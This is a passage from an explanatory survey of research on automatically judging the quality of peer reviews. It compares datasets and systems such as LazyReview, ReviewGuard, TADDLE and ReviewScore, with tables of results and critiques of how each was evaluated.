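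The table shows how two of the better models scored on the 50 segments of the third round. Each score is the percentage of correct answers with whichever input worked best, either the segment alone or the segment with the full review. The zero-shot scores are calculated from the published gains. Always choosing the most common answer would score 52.3 on the first task and 5.1 on the second.

| Model | Task | Zero-shot | One example | Fine-tuned |
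|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Lazy thinking or not | 82.7 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| SciTülu 7B | Lazy thinking or not | 71.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Which type | 28.9 | 31.1 | 59.4 |
| SciTülu 7B | Which type | 22.2 | 23.3 | 54.3 |

A single example produced most of the improvement on the first task, but the models became much better at naming the type only after fine-tuning. The exact scores are uncertain because each segment changes a score by two percentage points. On larger test sets, the fine-tuned Qwen model named the right type 45.5% of the time.

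Fine-tuning may also have taught the models less about lazy thinking than the table suggests. The table's scores count an answer as correct only if its wording matches the label. Purkayastha and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer meant the same as the label. By this more lenient measure, Qwen with one example scored 56.4 on naming the type even before fine-tuning. Much of the rise from 31.1 to 59.4 could therefore come from learning to write the label in the expected form. A manual check showed that the lenient measure accepts too many answers, so the size of this effect is unclear.

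GPT-4 had already selected the segments in the first task as likely lazy thinking, so roughly half or more of them were. Faults are rarer in full reviews, so the models' precision would be much lower there. High scores on this task therefore do not show that the models could screen ordinary reviews.

The labels seemed to help people write better reviews. Two PhD students rewrote 50 reviews using the expert labels, while two others rewrote the same reviews with only the guidelines. Judges found the version written with labels more constructive in 70% of comparisons and the version written without them more constructive in 25%. However, each group had only two writers, so the difference could reflect their writing ability rather than the labels.

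### LazyReviewPlus: several faults in one segment

LazyReview allows only one label per segment, although a reviewer can ask for an unnecessary experiment and also describe it too vaguely to carry out. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues (2026) presented LazyReviewPlus, a dataset in which a segment can have up to eight labels. It contains 1,309 sentences from 100 reviews and covers 18 types of lazy thinking and seven kinds of vagueness, such as writing that something "is not clear" without explaining why. On the 8% of the data that more than one person labelled, agreement was 0.53 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure.

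False accusations would annoy reviewers, so the researchers scored systems by a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{0.25 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Prompting alone did badly. The best of five open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, scored 0.23, and the other four scored 0.06 or less. Purkayastha and colleagues then divided the work between a language model and an ordinary statistical classifier. For each fault, the language model compares labelled segments and writes ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested experiment is essential to the paper's claims. It then answers all the questions for every segment, and the program records each answer as 1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for not relevant. The classifier, Extra-Trees, combines many randomised decision trees and learns from the expert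 labels which patterns of answers go with which faults.

With Microsoft's Phi-4 answering the questions, this system scored 0.51. When Phi-4 answered the same questions and then chose the labels itself, it scored only 0.12, so the questions are of little use without a classifier trained on expert labels. Training also helped without the questions, as RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 0.39 after training on the text of the segments. Training a small model on labelled data therefore gives more than half of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.51.

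The system can also be adjusted to be more or less cautious. At its most cautious, 90% of its labels were correct, but it found only 24% of the faults. At its least cautious, it found 67% of the faults, but only 42% of its labels were correct.

### ReviewGuard: labels made by GPT-4.1

Expert labels are expensive. For LazyReview, Purkayastha and colleagues used their fine-tuned Qwen model to label the remaining 1,276 segments, although it identified the right type only about half the time. *ReviewGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied almost entirely on model-made labels.

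ReviewGuard collected 24,657 reviews of 6,634 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. To find more deficient reviews, it selected papers on which one reviewer's score differed from the consensus by at least three points. GPT-4.1 labelled each whole review as sufficient or deficient and sorted the deficient ones into six overlapping subtypes: superficial, unconstructive, cursory, overly harsh or malicious, uninformed, and other. It labelled 3,232 reviews (13.1%) as deficient, most often for being unconstructive or superficial.

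GPT-4.1 was given each paper's title and abstract, but not the full text. This was enough to identify a rude review, but would rarely have been enough to check whether a review misquoted the paper or contained factual errors, which are part of the definitions of "cursory" and "uninformed". GPT-4.1 also received the reviews' metadata, which may have included their scores. The reviews it labelled deficient gave an average score of 3.74, compared with 5.37 for the others. Low scores may be a sign of careless reviewing, or they may have influenced GPT-4.1's labels.

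Two students checked samples of 100 reviews. Kappa was 0.49 in the first round and 0.88 in the second, after the researchers clarified the rules and revised GPT-4.1's prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's labels are reliable. But they present these figures as agreement between raters and don't separately report how well GPT-4.1 agreed with the students. The students could agree with each other and still disagree with GPT-4.1. At least one published example looks doubtful. GPT-4.1 labelled a review "overly harsh / malicious", but the excerpt praises the paper's presentation and admits to limited knowledge of the field. The harsh part may be elsewhere in the review.

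Because deficient reviews were scarce, GPT-4.1 also wrote seven synthetic reviews for each paper from its abstract, one sufficient and one for each of the six subtypes. This added 46,438 reviews. The researchers then trained five smaller models, with and without the synthetic reviews, to detect deficient ones. Each F1 score below is the average of the F1 scores for deficient and sufficient reviews, so a detector that flags nothing scores about 0.47.

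| Model | Trained and tested on real reviews | Trained on both, tested on real | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| SciBERT | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The synthetic reviews helped three models on real reviews and hurt the other two. Qwen 3 8B reached the highest score. Its published averages imply that it found about 10% of the deficient real reviews before augmentation and 35% after, while the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 88% to 71%. Naming the subtype remained much harder, though the best F1 for this task on real reviews rose from 0.25 to 0.33.

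### Whether the detectors learned GPT-4.1's habits

A detector trained on labels and text from a language model may learn that model's patterns instead of the faults. The scores of 0.95 look like near-perfect detection, so they are a good place to check for this problem.

If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, a detector that labels every synthetic review correctly but never flags a real one would find 39,804 of the 43,036 deficient reviews and raise no false alarms. Its average F1 would be 0.953, almost the same as BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa scored. A detector can therefore score 0.95 without finding any deficient real reviews. One that flagged every synthetic review, including the good ones, and no real review would score 0.85, more than Qwen 3 8B did.

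The middle column of the table shows that the detectors found some of the deficient real reviews, so they learned something that applies to real reviews. But GPT-4.1 made those labels too. If GPT-4.1 tends to label reviews with low scores as deficient, a detector that learned the same tendency would be counted as correct for it in every column. Only a test against human labels could reveal this problem, and Zhang and colleagues did not run one.

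### TADDLE: gathering evidence before naming a fault

ICLR, ICML and ACL Rolling Review now let reviewers declare that they used AI, so knowing that a model helped write a review isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. Duan and Li (2026) argue in *TADDLE* that such reviews are also harder to check. A person who hasn't read the paper tends to write a short, evasive review, while a model that has misread it writes a long, well-organised one with invented details. For example, the model might complain that a method handles only two categories when an appendix extends it to many. The judge can't detect this error from the review's wording and has to find the appendix.

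TADDLE is an agent, a system in which a language model decides which steps to take. The controlling model sees the review and the paper's abstract. It divides the review into factual claims, criticisms and expressions of attitude, and sends them to four tools:

- Verify compares claims with the full paper and returns a verdict with a quotation.
- Correct classifies the errors that Verify finds.
- Complete checks whether each criticism suggests a way to improve the paper.
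- Transform looks for bias and hostility.

The prompt forbids the controlling model from making any factual judgement without a result from Verify. A fifth component, Integrate, reads all the results and makes the final decision. The software rejects any answer given before Integrate has run. These rules force the system to collect evidence but do not guarantee that the evidence is correct. The four tools are the same language model with different prompts and inputs, and Integrate can overrule them.

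To test the system, Duan and Li had language models write 1,800 reviews of 50 ICLR papers. They told the models to act as competent reviewers or as reviewers with a particular fault, such as misreading figures. Eighteen experts then labelled the reviews by their content, regardless of the instructions. The main test used 90 reviews of ten papers, written by a model whose reviews were not in the training data. Of these reviews, 28 were deficient. The F1 scores here are for deficient reviews only.

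| System | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every review | 100% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with examples | 43% | 0.55 |
| GLM 4.7, prompted with examples | 79% | 0.59 |
| ReviewGuard, retrained (Llama 3.1 8B) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 53% | 0.66 |
| TADDLE without fine-tuning | 93% | 0.47 |
| TADDLE | 75% | 0.82 |

On average, TADDLE found 21 of the 28 deficient reviews and raised about two false alarms. GLM 4.7, the best model with plain prompting, found 22 but raised 25 false alarms. Naming the faults was again harder than detecting them. Pooled over all faults, F1 was 0.48 for TADDLE and 0.40 for the best prompted model. TADDLE also needs a lot of time and compute, about 11 minutes and 160,000 tokens per review.

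Even with evidence from the tools, Integrate without fine-tuning flagged almost everything and did no better than flagging every review. It had to learn from expert labels how serious a problem must be to count, much as the classifier in LazyReviewPlus did. Longformer, a small model for long texts, was trained on the same labels without any tools and came second. Its gap to TADDLE was not statistically significant on 90 reviews.

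Duan and Li removed each tool in turn to see how much it contributed. Removing Transform, which checks tone and bias, lowered F1 by 0.14, while removing Verify lowered it by only 0.08. This fits poorly with the argument that the evidence comes from comparing the review with the paper. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because the researchers had told some of the models to be hostile or biased. These comparisons are also unreliable. Turning off searches of outside literature lowered F1 by 0.13, or about eight more errors in 90 reviews. The system normally makes only about four such searches per 90 reviews, so something else must explain part of the drop.

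The benchmark also tests whether detectors learn a model's habits. Duan and Li compared how often each system flagged reviews by "faulty" and "competent" reviewers. For the retrained ReviewGuard, the difference was 29 percentage points on reviews of ICML papers, but only 6 points on reviews by Llama 3.3, a model that had written none of the training reviews. TADDLE's difference was 45 points on the ICML papers and 43 points on the Llama 3.3 reviews. The retrained ReviewGuard had probably learned how faults look in the writing of particular models. GPT-4.1's opinions were not the problem, because this version had learned from expert labels.

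Model-made labels can also help, however. TADDLE's training data included 2,705 reviews that an earlier version of Integrate had labelled. Duan and Li kept a label only if it matched the fault that the reviewing model had been told to show. Adding these reviews raised F1 on the expert labels from 0.75 to 0.82. Unlike ReviewGuard, TADDLE had an independent check on each of these labels and a test set labelled by people.

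### RottenReviews: language models against simple measurements

Some judges rate a whole review instead of listing its faults, and a program that counts words can predict such ratings surprisingly well. In *RottenReviews* (2025), Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues had 18 graduate students in artificial intelligence rate 753 reviews on 13 dimensions, including overall quality from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with those of three language models and with predictions from simple measurements such as length, politeness, readability and the number of questions.

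They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is the share of review pairs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For overall quality, GPT-4o reached 0.38, meaning it ranked about 69% of pairs as the students did. Linear regression and a random forest, two standard statistical methods, exceeded 0.45 using only the simple measurements. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored in between.

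Review length alone had a tau of 0.51 with overall quality. That figure comes from the full set of reviews and the others are averages over parts of it, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the statistical models evidently learned little beyond a preference for longer reviews. The students may have had the same preference. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people overvalued longer reviews even when the extra text was uninformative. The students, like the language models, saw only each paper's title and abstract, so they could not easily recognise a long review full of errors. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, longer comments were more often wrong.

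Length stops being useful when all reviews are long and polished. When Duan and Li retrained the RottenReviews models on model-written reviews, none scored above 0.46, slightly worse than flagging every review would score. Language models are also sensitive to presentation. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 model-based measures of review quality on 674 human reviews and on rewrites that preserved their content. The scores changed significantly for 23 of the measures.

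### Agreement and coverage

Judges agree far more on some named faults than on others, which a single label would hide. In TADDLE's benchmark, two experts independently labelled 90 reviews:

| Label | Reviews with the fault | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient or not | 28 | 0.64 |
| Unprofessional or hostile | 9 | 0.94 |
| Unsupported claims | 14 | 0.70 |
| Biased | 8 | 0.55 |
| Factual error about the paper | 16 | 0.38 |
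| Careless | 5 | 0.19 |
| Unconstructive | 3 | −0.03 |

The last two faults are too rare for a reliable estimate. Among the others, agreement was highest for hostility, which a judge can recognise from the review alone, and lowest for factual errors. To agree on a factual error, both experts have to notice the same doubtful claim and find the same passage in the paper. This makes agreement difficult even though factual errors ought to be the least subjective fault, since the paper either contains something or doesn't. A definition doesn't help experts find the same evidence. Definitions and examples help most when judges have seen the same problem but disagree about what to call it, as the students in LazyReview did at first.

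Judges that work from a list of faults ignore any fault not on it. LazyReview has no category for false statements, so the false claim that the program in the X-ray paper was trained only once would not be flagged as long as the reviewer argued it properly. LazyReview also leaves out undeserved praise, because all its segments come from the sections on weaknesses. Du and colleagues' broad label covers both. TADDLE includes factual errors, but Duan and Li reduced Du and colleagues' 23 error types to six, partly by dropping those that are rare in model-written reviews. Lists are also specific to a field. A rule against faulting a paper for testing only one language is useful at an NLP conference but irrelevant to a medical journal.

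## ReviewScore: checking the premises behind a criticism

Ryu and colleagues focused on false statements, which LazyReview leaves out and TADDLE's experts often disagreed about. Their method, ReviewScore, breaks a criticism into the statements it depends on, so a judge can check each one against the paper.

ReviewScore uses the label "misinformed" for wrong criticisms, criticisms with a wrong premise, and questions that the reviewed paper already answers. A premise is a statement that a conclusion depends on, and reviewers often leave premises unstated.

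The definition came from a small trial. Three graduate students each split the reviews of ten ICLR papers into review points and rated them by criteria of their own choosing. They mostly objected to five things: questions the paper had already answered, misunderstandings, requests outside the paper's scope, trivial details and unclear remarks. When one student called a point out of scope, trivial or unclear, the other two usually disagreed. At least two students usually agreed about answered questions and misunderstandings, so Ryu and colleagues kept only those two categories.

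### Questions, claims and arguments

ReviewScore sorts review points into three types:

- A question asks for something, such as "How many times did the authors train the program?"
- A claim is a criticism without a reason, such as "The improvement is small."
- An argument is a criticism with at least one reason, such as "The authors trained the program only once, so the improvement may be luck."

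The weaknesses in a review are either claims or arguments. A judge scores a claim from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and a question from 1 (the paper definitely answers it) to 5 (the paper definitely does not). A claim or question that scores 1 or 2 counts as misinformed. A score of 3 means "no verdict", so a point the judge can't decide on does not count as misinformed.

Arguments can be scored in two ways. In the simpler version, the judge gives the whole argument one score. The students in the trial often disagreed when they did this, because an argument can mix true and false premises and each student gave them different weights. In the more advanced version, the judge therefore scores every premise from 1 to 5, and one of two rules combines the scores. Under the strict rule, an argument is misinformed if any premise scores 1 or 2. The other rule takes a weighted average:

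$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the score of premise $i$, and $w_i$ is 0 if the premise is trivially true, 1 if it is probably trivial and 2 if it is not trivial. The average is less sensitive to single errors, since misjudging one premise doesn't necessarily make the judgment of the whole argument wrong.

### How the software reconstructs an argument

Scoring the premises behind a criticism requires first writing them down, a step philosophers call argument reconstruction. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) defines it as extracting all the stated and unstated premises and showing how they lead to the conclusion. The reconstruction is valid if the premises logically imply the conclusion. Ryu and colleagues also require it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately and completely represents what the reviewer wrote.

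People need a lot of time to do this, so Ryu and colleagues automated it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The argument about the X-ray paper shows how the steps work:

1. The model copies out the conclusion, "the improvement may be luck", and the stated reason, "the authors trained the program only once".
2. The model reads the paper and writes a list of premises, adding any that the reviewer left unstated. Suppose it adds "results from a single training run vary by chance".
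3. It translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements and the relations between them. This example needs only three letters: $O$ for "the authors trained only once", $V$ for "results from a single run vary" and $L$ for "the improvement may be luck".
4. The model writes a short program that uses Z3, a logic solver, to look for a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Here there is one, because nothing in the formulas connects $O$ and $V$ to $L$. The software tells the model that the reconstruction is invalid and asks for another.
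5. The model replaces the second premise with "if the authors trained only once, the improvement may be luck". The formulas are now $O$ and $O \rightarrow L$, and the solver finds no case in which both are true and $L$ is false.
6. The model translates the formulas back into English and compares the result with the original criticism. If the conclusion had become "the improvement is luck", the logic could still be valid, but the reconstruction would be stronger than what the reviewer wrote, and the model would have to try again.

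The software also rejects circular reconstructions, in which the conclusion is itself one of the premises. It stops after ten rounds at most.

The judge then scores the two premises. The paper reports five training runs, so the first premise gets a 1. For an "if" premise, the judge assumes the first half is true and scores the second half. An improvement from a single run may be luck, so the second premise gets a 5. The strict rule labels the argument misinformed. If the premises have weights of 2 and 1, their weighted average is 2.3.

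Because the software makes every argument valid, bad reasoning appears as a false premise. If a reviewer writes that the program is useless because the authors used X-rays from only two hospitals, the reconstruction will contain a premise like "if the X-rays come from only two hospitals, the program is useless". An argument can therefore count as misinformed even though the reviewer described the paper correctly. The judge can't check such a premise against the paper and has to rely on general knowledge, which makes the label more a matter of opinion than the definition suggests.

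### How good the reconstructions are

The checks raised the share of valid reconstructions from 89.5% to 100%, and human annotators' average faithfulness rating from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5. The model needed about three rounds on average.

The solver can only check the formulas, so a valid reconstruction may still leave out part of the criticism. One published example concerns a paper on getting models to break a question into smaller ones. The reviewer complained that the paper didn't explain whether the model could break down questions very unlike its examples, or why it combined the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction has a premise about the first complaint but none about the second, although Ryu and colleagues present it as faithful. This may be because the software looks for the smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion, and either complaint is enough to prove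 that the paper lacks insight. If the paper did explain how the model combines answers, a judge working from this reconstruction would miss the reviewer's mistake.

Adding unstated premises has the opposite risk, because the model may invent a premise that the reviewer doesn't hold. Song and colleagues sampled cases where their system, PremiseCheck, had wrongly given a correct comment a very low score. For comments from ReviewCritique, they traced 58% of these false alarms to the rewriting step, where the model had added to the reviewer's statement, blurred it or changed its target.

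### The labels

ReviewScore contains 657 review points: 143 questions, 92 claims and 422 arguments with 1,748 premises. Of these points, 84 come from a pilot study of five papers, and the other 573 come from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023.

Fifteen graduate students in artificial intelligence labelled the main set, in five groups of three with similar research interests. Each group chose eight papers. All three members rated every review point, and the median rating became the reference label. The work took 244 hours in total, or about two hours per person per paper. In those two hours, each annotator had to read the paper and rate about 14 review points and 38 premises. By comparison, Du and colleagues' annotators handled only one paper a week.

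Agreement among the students was low. The median Krippendorff's alpha across the five groups was 0.301 and the highest was 0.428, compared with 0.53 for LazyReviewPlus. Limiting the definition to errors of fact evidently didn't make the labelling easy.

According to these labels, 26.4% of questions and 15.2% of weaknesses were misinformed. Among the weaknesses, the share was 17.7% for arguments and 5.9% for claims. Ryu and colleagues don't give the underlying counts, but their precision and recall figures imply that 32 of 121 questions, 56 of 316 arguments and 5 of 85 claims were misinformed. These counts reproduce all the published percentages.

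The 40 papers had 365 arguments, so 49 are missing from the count, probably because the annotators skipped the premises of any argument whose reconstruction they rated below 4 for faithfulness. If so, the test of models as judges used only reconstructions that people had approved. A conference that ran the software on new reviews would have no such filter.

The share of misinformed points also depends on how a dataset treats doubtful cases. *PaperCritic*, a later work with the same first author, scores each point as unsound, uncertain or sound. It counts uncertain points as not sound, whereas ReviewScore would not count them as misinformed. GPT-5.4 labelled 45.0% of *PaperCritic*'s 23,215 review points as not sound. The higher figure may have other causes too, since a language model wrote more than a third of those points.

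### Results for eight models

Ryu and colleagues tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model received the text and tables of the main paper, but no figures or appendices. The researchers left out dedicated reasoning modes and ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting because they considered finding evidence more important to the task than long chains of thought. The prompts still asked each model to think step by step before giving a score.

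The table shows F1 for misinformed points, using the strict rule for arguments. The last row is the score a judge would get by flagging every point as misinformed, calculated from the shares above.

| Judge | Questions | Arguments | Claims | All points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.160 | 0.448 |
| GPT-5 | 0.543 | 0.426 | 0.125 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.512 | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.439 |
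| Qwen3 235B | 0.531 | 0.403 | 0.231 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o | 0.538 | 0.329 | 0.000 | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.551 | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.597 | 0.276 | 0.000 | 0.382 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.507 | 0.329 | 0.125 | 0.367 |
| Flag everything | 0.418 | 0.301 | 0.111 | 0.302 |

The paper reports an overall score of 0.409 for Llama 3.3 in its main results but 0.388 in its appendix. Only 0.388 is consistent with the model's precision and recall.

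Ryu and colleagues describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. On arguments, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 did worse than flagging every argument as misinformed would have, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, finding 38 of the 56 misinformed arguments but also flagging 72 sound ones. It had written the premises it was judging, which may have helped. GPT-4o flagged far fewer arguments, 14 correctly and 15 wrongly.

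Questions look easiest partly because more of them are misinformed, which raises F1 for any judge. Ryu and colleagues also report a weighted kappa that uses the full five-point scale and penalises large differences more than small ones. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did about equally well on questions (0.387) and arguments (0.380). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on arguments, and the other five models did better on questions.

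The F1 scores for claims mean very little because they depend on at most five misinformed claims. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored zero because they missed all of them, and finding one would have raised their scores above zero. Weighted kappa, which uses the scores of all the claims, was also low, at 0.165 or less for every model. This is better evidence that claims are hard to judge.

### Whole arguments or single premises

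Ryu and colleagues' main argument for reconstruction is that people and models agree more when they score premises instead of whole arguments. They compared the two approaches for four models. The middle column treats each premise as a separate item, without combining the scores.

| Judge | Measure | Whole argument | Separate premises | Premises combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | F1 | 0.185 | 0.262 | 0.458 |
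| GPT-5 | F1 | 0.243 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | F1 | 0.167 | 0.349 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek V3 | F1 | 0.203 | 0.163 | 0.276 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Weighted kappa | 0.153 | 0.280 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5 | Weighted kappa | 0.223 | 0.315 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weighted kappa | 0.138 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Weighted kappa | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The large gain in F1 is hard to interpret because the three columns use different reference labels. In the first, the annotators scored the argument as a whole. In the last, an argument counts as misinformed if the annotators' scores make any one of its premises false. With four or five premises per argument, this rule can label many arguments as misinformed that the same annotators would have accepted as a whole. This raises the base rate of misinformed arguments, which raises F1 even if the judge is no better.

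This effect could explain the entire gain. With combined premises, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 68% of the misinformed arguments and wrongly flagged 29% of the others. If it had the same two rates on a set in which only 4.3% of arguments were misinformed, its F1 would be 0.167, the same as its score on whole arguments. Ryu and colleagues don't report what share of arguments the annotators considered misinformed when scoring each as a whole. The nearest comparison is the 5.9% for claims, which the annotators also scored as a whole. At that share, Gemini's F1 would be 0.21. If the share for whole arguments was instead close to 17.7%, the base rate would explain very little of the gain.

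The last two columns show more directly what combining does, because both use the same judgements of the same premises. Combining those judgements raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's F1 from 0.262 to 0.458, which is more than two thirds of its total gain, and it accounts for all of DeepSeek V3's gain. Combining also hides some mistakes. If the experts reject an argument's second premise and the model rejects only its fourth, both label the argument misinformed, and the model gets full credit.

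The kappa scores are better evidence for checking premises. They use the weighted average, so one false premise doesn't decide the result, and for all four models most or all of the improvement appears before the premise scores are combined. People and models seem to agree more about single premises than about whole arguments. But part of the higher agreement may come from better labels rather than better judging, since the annotators found whole arguments hard to score consistently.

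A fairer test would compare both approaches on the same labels with a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. Song and colleagues came close, scoring both against the premise-based labels for 216 ReviewScore arguments. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 66.9 when it judged whole arguments. PremiseCheck, in which GPT-5.5 writes the premises and a much cheaper model called Jev checks them, reached 68.7. The 95% interval for the 1.8-point difference runs from −9.4 to 11.7, so this test can't establish which approach is better. The two approaches also used different models to read the paper.

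How the model writes the premises may matter more than whether it writes them at all. With an earlier prompt that asked for up to six premises, stated or unstated, PremiseCheck scored only 60.8 on the same arguments. The better prompt allows at most four premises, only one of which may be general knowledge. It avoids false alarms by leaving out premises that the reviewer never stated. This counts against reconstructing every unstated premise, which Ryu and colleagues' software has to do to make each argument valid.

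Splitting criticisms into premises seems to help mainly weaker judges. On the comments from ReviewCritique, Jev rose from 49.9 on whole comments, no better than guessing, to 63.0 on premises, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both. Song and colleagues found that, for factual errors, taking the lowest premise score works better than averaging the scores, but averaging is slightly better if the labels also include errors of judgement. This makes sense because one false premise is enough to make a comment factually wrong, but not enough to make a concern unimportant.

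### Why models and annotators disagreed

On average, the models labelled 31.2% of review points misinformed, compared with 17.8% for the annotators. The precision and recall figures imply a lower average of about 26%, but most models clearly flagged too many points.

Ryu and colleagues found two main causes of the disagreements. Sometimes the model misunderstood the review point or reasoned badly. In other cases, its score matched a minority of the annotators' scores but not the median. These two causes explain nearly all the disagreements on questions and arguments, and about half of those on claims. Because the annotators agreed so little with one another, some of the models' apparent errors are minority opinions.

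Another 36% of the disagreements over claims arose because the claim was a value judgement or gave no reason. One reviewer called a paper's experimental findings "somewhat trivial". The annotators gave this claim scores of 3, 4 and 4, so it counted as probably true. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 each listed the paper's contributions and gave the claim a 2. Neither side is clearly wrong, because nothing in the paper settles how trivial its findings are.

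Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Ryu and colleagues attribute this partly to overthinking. In one case, a premise stated that a method used the prompt "let's do this step by step", when the actual prompt was "let's think step by step". All three annotators and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the premise a 5, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 2 because of the wording. Under the strict rule, a single trivial objection like this is enough for the whole argument to be marked as wrong.

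Some errors had practical causes. The software that extracted text from the papers made mistakes, and the models couldn't see appendices. If a reviewer overlooks an experiment that is described only in an appendix, a judge without the appendix will miss it too.

Newer models may be closer to the limit set by the annotators' own disagreements. For *PaperCritic*, three experts and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort turned up, rated 226 review points from seven papers. GPT-5.4's scores for whether a point's premises were correct had an average rank correlation of 0.654 with each expert's scores, compared with 0.640 between experts. GPT-5.4 judged each point as a whole, without a formal reconstruction. However, rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so GPT-5.4 could still flag many more points than the experts do.

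### Showing the judge the authors' response

Ryu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 both with and without the authors' response, a comparison missing from Du and colleagues' test.

| Scored item | F1 without | F1 with | Weighted kappa without | Weighted kappa with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, each scored as a whole | 0.211 | 0.286 | 0.178 | 0.212 |
| Separate premises | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.271 | 0.312 |
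| Arguments, premises combined | 0.329 | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.340 |
| Questions | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.324 |
| Claims | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.225 |
| All review points | 0.367 | 0.449 | 0.333 | 0.377 |

The response helped most with arguments, probably because authors know where in the paper to find the evidence against a false premise. For questions, F1 hardly changed and kappa fell. Authors usually answer a reviewer's question whether or not the paper already did, so an answer in the response is weak evidence of what the paper contained. It might mislead a judge that treats the response as part of the paper.

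The improvement on arguments doesn't prove that the model became more accurate. The annotators could read the discussion between authors and reviewers, which may have swayed them. If the authors persuaded both the annotators and the model of something false, the two would agree and the model's score would rise.

When given the response, Claude Sonnet 4 reached an overall F1 of 0.449, almost the same as the 0.448 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached without it. Ryu and colleagues point out that this is more than twice the best score in Du and colleagues' test, 0.220. But misinformed points are almost three times as common in ReviewScore as deficient sentences are in ReviewCritique, so flagging everything scores 0.30 on ReviewScore and only 0.12 on ReviewCritique. The older result is 1.9 times its baseline, which is better than the newer result's 1.5.

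## Peerify: checking reviewers' claims against the paper

A meta-reviewer can check a judge's verdict faster if the judge shows which part of the paper it relied on. A review statement is grounded if something in the paper supports it. The 2025 dataset CLAIMCHECK links criticisms to the sentences they dispute. Two 2026 systems, Peerispect and Peerify, search the paper for evidence about the reviewer's statements.

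### CLAIMCHECK: linking criticisms to the claims they dispute

*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) contains 168 criticisms from 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS rejected. Each criticism disputes a claim in the paper. For example, if the X-ray paper claimed that its program works at any hospital, a reviewer might object that the images came from only two. Ou and colleagues left out accepted papers because only the revised versions are public. They also left out complaints that something is missing.

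Six of the researchers labelled the criticisms. For each one, they picked the claims it directly disputes from a list that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper, and they found at least one such claim for 120 of the 168 criticisms. They also rated each criticism from 1 to 5 for validity and for objectivity, and assigned it one or more types: insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, novelty, clarity, related work or other. A validity of 1 means the criticism makes no sense or doesn't apply to the paper, and 5 means the authors would have to heavily revise or drop the claim. The published ratings cover 155 criticisms, of which 21 (14%) scored 1 or 2 for validity.

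In a pilot on five reviews, the annotators agreed on some labels much more than on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for novelty, 0.45 for insufficient evidence, and below 0.2 for both validity and objectivity. As in ReviewScore, one cause of disagreement was that many criticisms made several points at once, and the annotators weighted these differently. After the pilot, only one person labelled each review.

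Ou and colleagues then tested four models, all released by early 2025, on three kinds of task. The models had to find the disputed claims, label and rewrite the criticism, and write a criticism of a given claim from scratch.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the disputed claims | F1, exact match | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Recognise a criticism of novelty | Alpha | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
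| Recognise "insufficient evidence" | Alpha | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rate validity | Alpha | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Make the criticism more specific | Judges preferred the rewrite | 12.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Write a criticism from scratch | Same as or similar to the reviewer's | 18.7% | 14.1% | 19.5% | 16.7% |

The models were good at recognising the type of criticism, which is often clear from the reviewer's wording. For example, a reviewer who doubts a paper's novelty usually writes "novel" somewhere. No model scored above 0.27 on rating validity, the task closest to what a meta-reviewer needs. Agreement among the experts was also low in the pilot, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the labels.

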